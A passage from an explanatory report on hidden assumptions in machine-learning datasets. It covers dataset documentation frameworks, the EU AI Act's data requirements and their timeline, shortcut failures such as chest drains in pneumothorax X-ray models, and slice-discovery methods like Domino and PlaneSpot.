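Labelling rules would be easier to test. A company could give the same thousand street images to two groups of labellers, one with its usual instructions and one with instructions in the DARS format. It could compare how often people within each group disagree about wheelchair users, road workers and people pushing bicycles, then train one detector on each set of labels and count the pedestrians each detector misses.

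## Does writing the assumptions down help, and what does the law require?

Data requirements help a team that has not yet collected its data, but many teams train on data that other people collected for other reasons. These teams depend on whatever the collectors wrote about the data. Researchers have therefore drawn up standard questions for dataset makers to answer, and European law will make some of the answers compulsory.

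### What the documents ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes documenting datasets the way electronics manufacturers document components, with a sheet listing each component's operating conditions and test results. Dataset makers answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, how others might use it, and who will maintain it. They also say whether the data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they checked that the sample represents it, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

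*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes structured summaries of datasets for readers with different needs. Each card begins with an overview, then gives decisions and assumptions that nobody could work out from the data.

People usually write both kinds of document about a dataset that already exists. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes a document for each stage of the work, so that teams deliberate about their choices rather than only justify them afterwards. It adapts five documents from software engineering and gives each one a named owner. The last column of this table shows what the invented pedestrian-detector company might have written.

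| Document | What it asks | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for what, and what properties must it have? | Pedestrians anywhere on the road |
| Design document | How will the team meet the requirements, and what does it assume? | Cars save an image when they slow down for a crossing |
| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and what surprised it? | Labellers asked whether wheelchair users count |
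| Testing report | Do the data meet the requirements, and are they safe to use? | No check away from crossings, because no label records location |
| Maintenance plan | How will the team find and fix errors and outdated data? | New images whenever the camera position changes |

The company could have noticed its problem by comparing the first two entries, because saving images at crossings is a poor way to find pedestrians anywhere on the road. A datasheet written at the end might have described the images accurately without mentioning what the company had wanted.

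The testing report template also has a table for untested requirements, with a reason for each. This is useful because a missing test is otherwise easy to overlook. Hutchinson and colleagues add that if a team struggles to turn a requirement into a test with a clear pass or fail, the requirement may be unclear.

### Questions that draw out an unnoticed assumption

If a form asks authors to list their assumptions, they can list only the ones they have noticed. The invented company's engineers would probably have left crossings off such a list, just as they left them out of the requirements. But they could easily have answered a factual question, such as what makes the car save an image. Whoever answers doesn't need to see why the answer matters, as long as a reader does.

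Other questions make authors look at their work as a critic would. The design template suggests that they consider which questions they would dread. In it, they also name the other datasets they considered and explain why those were unsuitable, which can reveal what they took for granted about their own. For the testing report, someone acts as an attacker and looks for ways that using the data could do harm.

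*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic method, taken from the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. The paper treats an assumption as a premise that supports a *target*, which is whatever someone wants to conclude or achieve. People often leave the premise unstated, and sometimes the target too. For example, a developer might drop some text sources from a dataset without explaining why, and a colleague then has to reconstruct the argument. A reviewer can therefore start from the target and work out what would have to be true for the developer's action to achieve it.

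Mothilal and colleagues take their worked example from Google's technical report on PaLM 2, a language model. On a standard form, the team answered "No" to whether it had prioritised any subgroups or perspectives when choosing annotators, the people who label data. Mothilal and colleagues take the target to be inclusive hiring and look for three kinds of premises.

| What the premise concerns | Unstated assumption |
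|---|---|
| What the target means | All groups are equally represented to begin with, so none needs priority |
| Whether the action is appropriate | Doing nothing is better than raising or lowering a group's share |
| Whether the action achieves the target | If nobody gives any group priority, hiring will be inclusive |

The PaLM 2 team may not have held any of these beliefs, and wouldn't have needed to if it mainly wanted to hire annotators quickly. Mothilal and colleagues recognise that an analyst may infer an argument that a practitioner never made. But even a wrong reconstruction gives the analyst and practitioner something more definite to discuss than the answer "No".

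The method also works on the health-cost program, where it produces the premise that the health system spends about the same amount per unit of need on everyone. Many doctors would have disputed that premise if they had seen it.

### Six assumptions behind an accuracy figure

A test score also depends on assumptions that people seldom state. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 195 papers from three leading conferences on language and vision. In 175 of them, researchers tested models on data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 papers used any other kind of test data, and 26 gave error bars.

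That is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know what will happen when it meets real users, and six assumptions lead from that question to an accuracy figure. Here X is the input, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the model's answer, lower-case letters stand for single cases, and primes mark the test data:

Understand(model + setting)

≈ Utility(model + setting)

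≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y)

≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y)

≈ average of Utility(ŷ, y)

≈ P(ŷ = y)

≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

In this deliberately loose notation, each ≈ means that evaluators treat two things as interchangeable, not that anyone has shown them to be numerically close. The example is a hypothetical app that helps blind people identify groceries in their pantries from photographs.

**Consequentialism** reduces the question to the app's direct, measurable effects. An evaluator who accepts it won't ask whether the makers obtained and labelled the photographs ethically, whether blind people took part in the design, or whether the app might encourage someone to build a similar one for medicines, where mistakes are more dangerous.

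**Abstractability from context** reduces a person's kitchen to a photograph, the model's answer and the correct answer. This leaves out whether the app can pass a difficult photograph to a human helper, and whether people will start buying the products the app recognises best.

**Input myopia** means ignoring the photograph once the model has answered. The evaluator then can't tell whether the app makes more mistakes on uncommon products. Those mistakes could mainly affect people who cook less common cuisines or have medical diets. The invented company did the same when it counted missed pedestrians without looking at where they stood.

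**Quantifiability** means giving each answer a single number and averaging the numbers. Greater independence may matter to users in ways that no such number captures. An average also depends on what the evaluator counts. Imagine 1,000 test photographs, of which one user took 910 and nine others took ten each. If the app is right on 98% of the first user's photographs and 60% of everyone else's, its accuracy is

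(0.98 × 910 + 0.60 × 90) / 1,000 = 94.6%

But the average accuracy per user is

(98% + 9 × 60%) / 10 = 63.8%

**Equivalence of failures** means that every error is treated as equally serious. Confusing two shapes of pasta then counts as much as confusing a food that contains peanuts with one that doesn't. A version of the app that makes 40 mistakes in 1,000, ten of them about allergens, scores higher than one that makes 60, all about pasta.

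**Test data validity** means that the test photographs resemble the ones users will take. Blind people's photographs may be out of focus, badly lit or poorly framed, and their pantries may hold products that the test set lacks.

Better photographs would help make the test data valid, and recording the product and user for each photograph would help an evaluator see differences that the average hides. But no dataset can settle whether consent matters apart from its consequences. An evaluator may conclude after careful thought that only outcomes count, so consequentialism isn't a mistake in the way that an unrepresentative test set is.

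Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* turns the six assumptions into a worksheet for checking a finished data card. For consequentialism, it suggests asking whether the card focuses only on measurable or first-order effects. It repeats that question under equivalence of failures and test data validity, probably by mistake. Answering it under test data validity would not tell a reviewer whether the test photographs resemble users' own. A later page describes that gap correctly, but a team in a hurry might not reach it.

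### Do the documents help in practice?

The most direct evidence comes from *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and had them think aloud while they used it to solve a machine learning problem. Eleven also got a datasheet. They consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the twelve without one.

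The experiment was small, and it tested people reading a datasheet, not writing one. Boyd already knew that the dataset had problems, so the result doesn't show that engineers who fill in a datasheet about their own data will discover something new. Mentioning a problem is also easier than giving up a dataset because of it.

Documentation can help readers only if developers fill it in. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Developers had completed every suggested section of the card for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even the popular datasets' cards devoted only about 2% of their text to considerations for using the data, the section where a warning about an assumption would most naturally belong.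 *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024) found a similar pattern for models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Counts of completed sections probably flatter the documents, because PaLM 2's "No." would count as an answer.

Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, about how they handle assumptions at work. The interviewees didn't agree on what an assumption is. Some thought of assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, since otherwise there would be no work to do. Teams tend to turn such assumptions into requirements or move them to a section on limitations, and seldom examine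 them again.

Other interviewees associated assumptions with particular steps, such as cleaning the data. These assumptions are easier to check, but people don't always have time to do it. One scientist's team assumed that empty fields had no meaning. That assumption would be wrong in hospital records, where a blank often reflects a doctor's decision not to order a test.

Most teams looked for assumptions only after something had surprised them. A technical lead described rechecking a model's most important inputs because its results were better than expected. This check can catch cases where the answers were accidentally included in a model's inputs. It would not have caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia project or the flaw in the invented company's detector, because neither produced a suspicious score.

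Written records didn't help much. Some people noted assumptions in change logs and others in product requirements, usually without saying what the assumptions were for. Another technical lead shortened such notes to simple sentences and later forgot what the notes meant. A lead data scientist went straight to the technical documentation of language models and treated the accompanying safety reports like "terms and conditions".

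One designer had worked with a questionnaire that required teams to write a plan for mitigating each risk they identified. Colleagues complained that a team could propose a terrible system and still meet the requirements by promising to mitigate every risk.

The researchers chose these 22 people from 52 volunteers, and 18 of them worked in the Global North, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is. People also can't describe assumptions they have never noticed, so Mothilal and colleagues had the interviewees analyse passages from the documentation of three language models. Technical staff often stopped questioning a claim once it came with a number, such as "40% higher".

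### What documents about a whole collection leave out

A document can be complete and accurate about a collection as a whole but contain little about the part readers need. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets that developers use to train or test models on harmful content. They examined each dataset's Hausa, Swahili and French material separately, which gave them 25 language subsets. For each subset, they compared the claims in the dataset's paper with the paper's detailed tables and, where possible, with the downloadable files.

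Only six of the 25 subsets had a published figure for how well annotators agreed in the subset's language. Some of the other 19 had no human labels, so there was no agreement to report. The lowest published figure was a kappa of 0.13, only slightly better than chance, for Kenyan social media passages that local fact-checkers had sorted into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech.

The makers of the Kenyan data openly reported and discussed the low agreement figure. Onuoha and colleagues think it reflects the categories more than the annotators, because the makers had designed the grades for comparisons between countries. If so, the dataset depended on the assumption that Kenyan readers distinguish the same three grades of speech as everyone else. The makers exposed the problem by calculating agreement for Kenya separately, whereas a single average over all countries could have hidden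 it.

UbuntuGuard, a collection of safety policies and conversations translated into African languages, set 70 as the lowest acceptable score for translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa conversations 93.31, but the Hausa policies scored only 66.37. UbuntuGuard reported that score but released the Hausa policies anyway, and it presents ten African languages as comparably covered. Someone who read only the general description would not know that the Hausa policies had failed UbuntuGuard's own test.

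A dataset's files can also differ from its paper. The paper on TukaBench, another collection, describes 986 items in Hausa, but the downloadable version had 300. Four of the Swahili datasets share many tweets under different labels, so a developer who tests a model on two of them may wrongly assume the tests are independent.

Onuoha and colleagues also rated the severity of each gap, but only one person rated each subset, so their own ratings have no measure of agreement between raters.

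In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked whether the documentation for 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images states whose language and needs each resource represents. On each criterion, two annotators gave a resource zero points if its documentation did not mention the information, one if it stated the information explicitly, and two if outsiders could also inspect it through data, metadata or scoring rules.

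| What the documents cover | Resources that mention it, out of 16 | Resources where outsiders can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 16 | 16 |
| Which users or settings the results should represent | 16 | 0 |
| How scoring treats equivalent answers | 12 | 11 |
| Who supplied the labels or judgements | 9 | 0 |
| Web addresses, language tags or other source metadata | 6 | 5 |
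| Conventions for spelling, dates, units and so on | 4 | 1 |

The zero for intended users is partly due to a demanding standard. A clear sentence such as "these questions are for clinicians in American hospitals" would answer most readers' question but earn only one point. To earn two, the makers might have to report results separately for each intended group. Another possible reason for the contrast with sources is that dataset makers know where they got their material but may never have decided whom the results should apply to.

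The missing conventions can affect scores. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to questions in DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, and rewrote them with another valid spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. This shows that the scorer relies on an assumption about how people write, which a British user could easily violate while answering correctly. The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall running from 36 to 92 percentage points, and it included only answers that could be rewritten this way, so the result doesn't measure how much a typical model's overall score would change.

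### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this documentation by law. Its strictest rules on data apply to *high-risk* systems, which include systems for certain listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. The cases in the last column below illustrate the kind of problem each duty addresses. They are not legal precedents, and the Act did not govern them.

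| Part of Article 10 | Duty | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Address how people collected the data and where it came from | Cars that save images only at crossings |
| 2(d) | Formulate assumptions, especially about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" | Cost as a stand-in for medical need |
| 2(f) and (g) | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or rights, and act on them | Black patients who are sicker than white patients with the same score |
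| 2(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | No images of snow |
| 3 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Children's X-rays as the comparison for adults with COVID-19 |
| 4 | Take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | A city where people cross wherever they like |

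(Article 10 would not apply directly to the invented company's detector, because cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws.)

Paragraph 2(d) comes close to requiring developers to state their dataset assumptions. A developer who uses a proxy label has to consider what the label measures, and an honest answer would include a statement such as "cost represents need."

The Act's data requirements depend on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider can therefore lighten its duties by specifying a narrower use. But the definition also covers sales material and promotional statements, as well as instructions and technical documentation, so a company can't describe a narrow purpose in its technical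 file and advertise a broad one.

Providers must also assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Improper use, in which a dataset's assumptions fail, can happen without such misuse. For example, a hospital may follow every instruction for a sepsis model and still have patients for whom the model works badly. The Act addresses this mainly by requiring that data be representative and take account of the setting of use. It also requires *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

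Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them. The provider must also explain its main design choices and assumptions, including those about the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public has no general right to read it. Deployers get instructions for use, which must cover known limitations and, where appropriate, relevant information about the data. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so the system may go on sale without an independent assessor having read the assumptions.

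Companies that offer *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a different duty, which is to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the main public datasets, licensed data, websites that the company's software copied, user data and synthetic data. The summary helps copyright holders and others learn whether a company may have trained a model on their material, but it reveals much less about assumptions. A company could complete it without describing what it told the raters who compared its model's answers, or how those raters resolved conflicts between helpfulness and caution.

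### When the duties apply

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, although companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The duties on high-risk systems were due to follow from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So in October 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply to anyone. Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

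The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. An engineer can't tell from words such as "sufficiently representative" how many examples to collect, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties that standard covers, but only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

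The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, missed that date and in October 2025 adopted special measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. Their programme includes one standard on the quality and governance of datasets and another on managing bias. Until these are final, companies have to interpret Article 10 largely for themselves. Even then, a standard may specify only a procedure and leave each company to decide which groups and conditions matter for its product.

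### Can a duty to write reveal what the writer does not know?

Taken literally, a duty to state assumptions can't cover those that a dataset's makers haven't noticed. ImageNet's makers, for instance, may not have known how much their threshold for agreement among labellers mattered, and a stricter law would not have changed that.

A duty to measure can do more. If the invented company had been required to report its detection rate separately for each kind of place where people cross, the results would have exposed the problem even if nobody had suspected it. The Kenyan agreement figure came from the same kind of routine calculation. Article 10 could have this effect where it requires providers to compare their data with the people and places in the intended setting. But someone still has to choose the categories, and a company that reports results by weather and time of day may never think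 to break them down by where people cross.

Writing an assumption down also helps when the reader knows something the writer doesn't. NVIDIA may have thought the independence assumption stated on the card for its Korean personas was a harmless simplification, but Bae used that statement to choose what to check. Without it, an auditor would have had to guess which of a great many combinations of fields to test.

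That audit was possible because NVIDIA had published both the card and the data. Under the AI Act, the equivalent statement about a hiring system could stay in a file that only the provider and the authorities may read. An official might spot a weak assumption about job applicants, but a recruiter or a rejected applicant would be more likely to know that it was false.

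## Can tests find blind spots that nobody has named?

Stress tests, like results broken down by weather and time of day, can reveal only the problems that someone thought to look for. To find other blind spots, developers have to search the data or the model's errors for patterns they didn't expect.

### The chest-drain case

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it. It can kill, but is usually harmless once treated. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

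In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87, about the same as the published result it was meant to reproduce. A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The dataset didn't label drains, so he labelled them in the test images himself.

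The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. When the model flagged a patient with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for patients without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

That share may be too high. Later labels for the same collection, used in *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), show drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax. But *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that models did better on patients with drains in two collections, although the gap was smaller in one of its experiments (0.85 against 0.77).

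The problem began with ChestX-ray14's labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers extracted them from radiologists' reports, and that some X-rays taken after treatment still have a positive label. Anyone who trains a diagnostic model on this dataset assumes that patients labelled with a pneumothorax look like patients who still need a diagnosis.

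Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised groups within a class that may affect how a model performs. They compare three ways to look for such groups. One is for an expert to list the groups in advance and label the test set by group. Using this method, they found that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of subtle ones. The method misses any group that the expert leaves off the list.

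An expert can instead examine the model's errors, as the radiologist did. He had to recognise the pattern when he saw it, but he didn't have to suspect drains beforehand.

The last method is to have a computer group the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a standard clustering algorithm to the model's internal representation of each collapsed lung. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of patients had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. Someone comparing the two sets of images would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. But the same method barely worked on bone X-rays. The model there did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

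### Checks that need only the data

Developers can look for some hidden patterns before they have a model to test. For example, they can train a simple model on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. This is called a *partial-input baseline*, and a high score suggests that the dataset contains a hidden pattern that predicts the label.

The best-known examples come from textual inference datasets. Each item has two sentences and a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Nobody is making music" contradicts "A woman is playing the violin". The second sentence, called the hypothesis, should not reveal the label by itself. A *hypothesis-only model* receives only that sentence, so if it does much better than guessing, the way people wrote the hypotheses must reveal some of the labels.

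Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with each of three labels. Writers who had to contradict a sentence used words such as "nobody" or "never" in 400 of their hypotheses, while those words appear in 50 hypotheses with each of the other labels. A model that answers "contradicts" whenever it finds such a word and "follows" otherwise would be right on 400 + 950 = 1,350 of the 3,000 pairs, or 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

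Developers don't have to suspect a particular word, such as "nobody", for this test to work. They only have to decide which part of the input shouldn't be enough to predict the label. Blacking out the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays is the same kind of check. It might have missed the chest drains, though, because it would also hide much of the tube.

A high score doesn't prove that a model trained on the whole input will rely on the giveaway. The partial input may also contain legitimate information, as a patient's age does in many medical datasets. A low score is even less conclusive. If hypotheses that repeat most of the first sentence's words are usually labeled "follows", a model that never receives the first sentence can't detect the pattern.

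Another check is to write constraints that the data must satisfy and have a program test them. A constraint might require that ages lie between 0 and 120, or that at most 5% of a column is blank. Programs can also infer constraints from existing data, which helps catch later batches that differ from it. But inferred constraints contain the same assumptions as the data they came from. If every image in the invented pedestrian company's collection comes from near a crossing, the next batch will too, and the check will pass.

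Sihler, Gerstl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis*, propose inferring constraints from the code that people use to analyse the data. Their example is an eight-line script in the language R that reads a table, averages a score for each age, compares two groups with a t-test and draws a plot. They identify ten implicit assumptions in it. Five concern the software, files and variables that the script needs, and the other five concern the data:

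- The table has columns called "age" and "score".
- The scores are numbers.
- The table used for the t-test has columns called "score" and "group".
- The "group" column contains exactly two groups.
- The values meet the t-test's statistical conditions, such as independence.

A program could find most of these assumptions by tracing how the script uses each column, then add checks that run whenever someone reuses the script. The last assumption is the most dangerous because violating it produces a wrong result without an error message. It is also the hardest to infer, because neither the code nor the table shows whether two measurements are independent.

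The proposal is only partly built. The team's software can track column names and table sizes. It has also searched 8,160 real R projects for scripts that silently depend on other scripts, and found them in 14.6% of the projects. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can work out every such property of every possible script.

Even a perfect version would recover only what the code relies on. It could infer from the health-cost program that every patient must have a numerical cost, but not that cost is assumed to reflect medical need, because the code would run the same way whether or not it did.

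### How Domino searches for failing groups

A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, and *slice discovery* is the search for slices on which a model does badly. If the data are a table with columns such as age and region, a program can try many combinations of columns. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used three-step method for data without such columns, such as photographs.

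Domino turns each image into an embedding, using a model such as CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. Two photographs of people on empty roads should therefore have embeddings close to each other and to that of the phrase "a person on an empty road".

**Slice.** Domino then sorts the images into groups. Let z be an image's embedding, y its true label and ŷ the prediction of the model under test. Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several slices, and that within a slice j the embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud while the labels and predictions have fixed probabilities. It chooses the slices that maximise

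Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

If γ is zero, Domino uses only the embeddings, so it groups images that look alike. A larger γ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of error. Users have to choose a balance, because a group of similar images may contain few errors, and images with the same kind of error may have nothing else in common.

Finally, to describe a slice in words, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes the slice from the rest of that class. It then returns the phrase, out of thousands, whose embedding is closest to the result.

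In the invented company's first test, the detector missed 120 of the 200 pedestrians away from crossings. If CLIP's embeddings reflect whether the road has white stripes, Domino could put many of the 120 in one slice and describe it as "a person on an empty road", even if the company hadn't recorded where anyone stood.

*PlaneSpot* takes a different approach to the embedding. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, start from the tested model's own internal representation and compress it to two dimensions, because clustering is generally easier with fewer. They add the model's confidence as a third dimension, cluster the images of one class, and rank the clusters by

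error rate × number of errors

For the invented company, a cluster of the pedestrians away from crossings would score 0.60 × 120 = 72. A cluster of those at crossings would score 0.01 × 98, or about 1. PlaneSpot doesn't describe its clusters, so a person has to look at each one and work out what its images share.

A model that relies on chest drains must represent them somehow, so its own embeddings can help to reveal that reliance. But they may not capture a difference that the model never learned to detect. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, outside embeddings were much better overall for finding failing slices than the tested model's own. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue.

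### Tests on known blind spots

To test a search method, researchers need models whose blind spots they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they made a model fail on a known slice of the data by making that slice rare in training, linking the label to a misleading cue, or giving the slice wrong labels. They also used simulated models whose errors they could control completely.

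Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In tests on photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

But simply sorting examples by true label and prediction beat Domino's clustering when the model relied on a misleading cue, as in the chest-drain case. This sorting puts all the missed collapsed lungs in one group, for instance. If a cue causes most of a model's errors, those errors may already form a fairly good slice.

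A search method can also report groups that aren't real blind spots. These false reports are hard to count on ordinary photographs, because a model may have real blind spots that nobody knows about. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained models to detect squares but deliberately mislabelled some combinations, such as pictures containing both a square and a circle. The models then got nearly every picture with those combinations wrong and nearly all the others right.

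A reported group counts as part of a true blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures belong to that blind spot. The method has found a blind spot if such groups together cover at least 80% of it. The two main measures are then

discovery rate = blind spots found / all true blind spots

false discovery rate = reported groups that match no true blind spot / all reported groups

Plumb and colleagues also trained models with planted blind spots on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for these because the task was harder. (Barlow and Spotlight are two earlier methods.)

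| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Even the best method missed more than half of the planted blind spots in real photographs. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs, so the low rates in the middle column may not carry over to them.

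The methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two of them into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras. All the methods were less likely to find a blind spot that depended on where the square was in the picture. They might therefore miss the blind spot of the invented company's detector, which failed on people because of where they stood, though the white stripes might make the difference easier to detect.

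Planted blind spots may also differ from ones that arise naturally. Plumb and colleagues created theirs with wrong labels, which teach a model to give the wrong answer. A model that fails on people away from crossings because its training data included few of them may make less consistent mistakes.

### What people conclude from a slice

Finding a group of errors is of little use if people misunderstand what the errors have in common. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the other 10%, and someone looking at those photos could conclude that the model never recognises zebras near people.

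*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this kind of mistake happens. Fifteen computer science students examined groups of COCO photographs and wrote down where they thought a model failed, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The model's errors had arisen naturally. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or, for comparison, a random sample of the errors.

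The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on that type of object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
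| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and randomly chosen errors could easily be due to chance. Even randomly chosen errors led to a correct description about a third of the time, so a team with no special software can learn something by looking through its model's mistakes.

Even when a participant's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot slices generally. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

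The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for each of the others. The results therefore apply least to rare situations, where blind spots are especially likely.

The best evidence that these methods can help experts find something new comes from chest X-rays. Olesen and colleagues used a similar method to investigate why pneumothorax models had performed differently on men and women. Their clusters pointed to chest drains, which in some groups of patients were more common in one sex. When they tested the model on patients selected so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant.

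They then applied the method to atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses or fails to inflate, and noticed ECG cables (wires from heart monitors) in many of the X-rays. To check, they looked for cables in 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters.

| | Cluster with the best predictions | Cluster with the worst predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 10% had cables | 95% had cables |
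| Patients with atelectasis | 99% had cables | 50% had cables |

The model apparently treated cables as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues had not known about this cue beforehand, and they used their method to choose which few hundred images to label. But they were not radiologists and labelled the images themselves, and they did not test whether removing the cables from images changed the predictions.

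### Newer methods and language models

Some newer methods try to trace errors to their causes in the training data. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each training example affected the model's error on each test example, then groups test examples that the same training examples affected in similar ways. In the chest-drain case, this might group the missed patients together because training images with drains influenced the model's errors on all of them, even if the patients looked different from each other. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks, including SpotCheck.

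Others use language models to suggest what might go wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe a method for systems that locate objects in images. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". It also reads captions of sample images and suggests patterns specific to the dataset. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then judges how well each object fits each suggestion. If a and b are the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no", the match is

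c = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The method keeps a suggestion if the detector makes more errors as c rises, so it doesn't need to sort objects into neat groups. A sentence can also express a relationship, such as "a person partly hidden behind a car", that a list of tags might miss.

In the standard version of this check, Zhang and colleagues sort the objects by c, divide them into overlapping windows, which can contain as few as five objects, and use the steepest slope in any window. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes it easier for chance patterns to pass. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that tests for statistical significance.

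To evaluate the method, the researchers had three experts examine the errors of several detection and segmentation models on about 12,000 images and define 42 types of failure. On detection errors, an average of 7.3 of the top ten objects in GH-ESD's slices belonged to the right type, compared with 6.3 for the best competing method. But before the test, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the 42 types with the correct answer. This made the evaluation cleaner but removed any failure that the experts hadn't named. So the benchmark can show that a method rediscovers failures the experts noticed, but not that it finds ones they overlooked.

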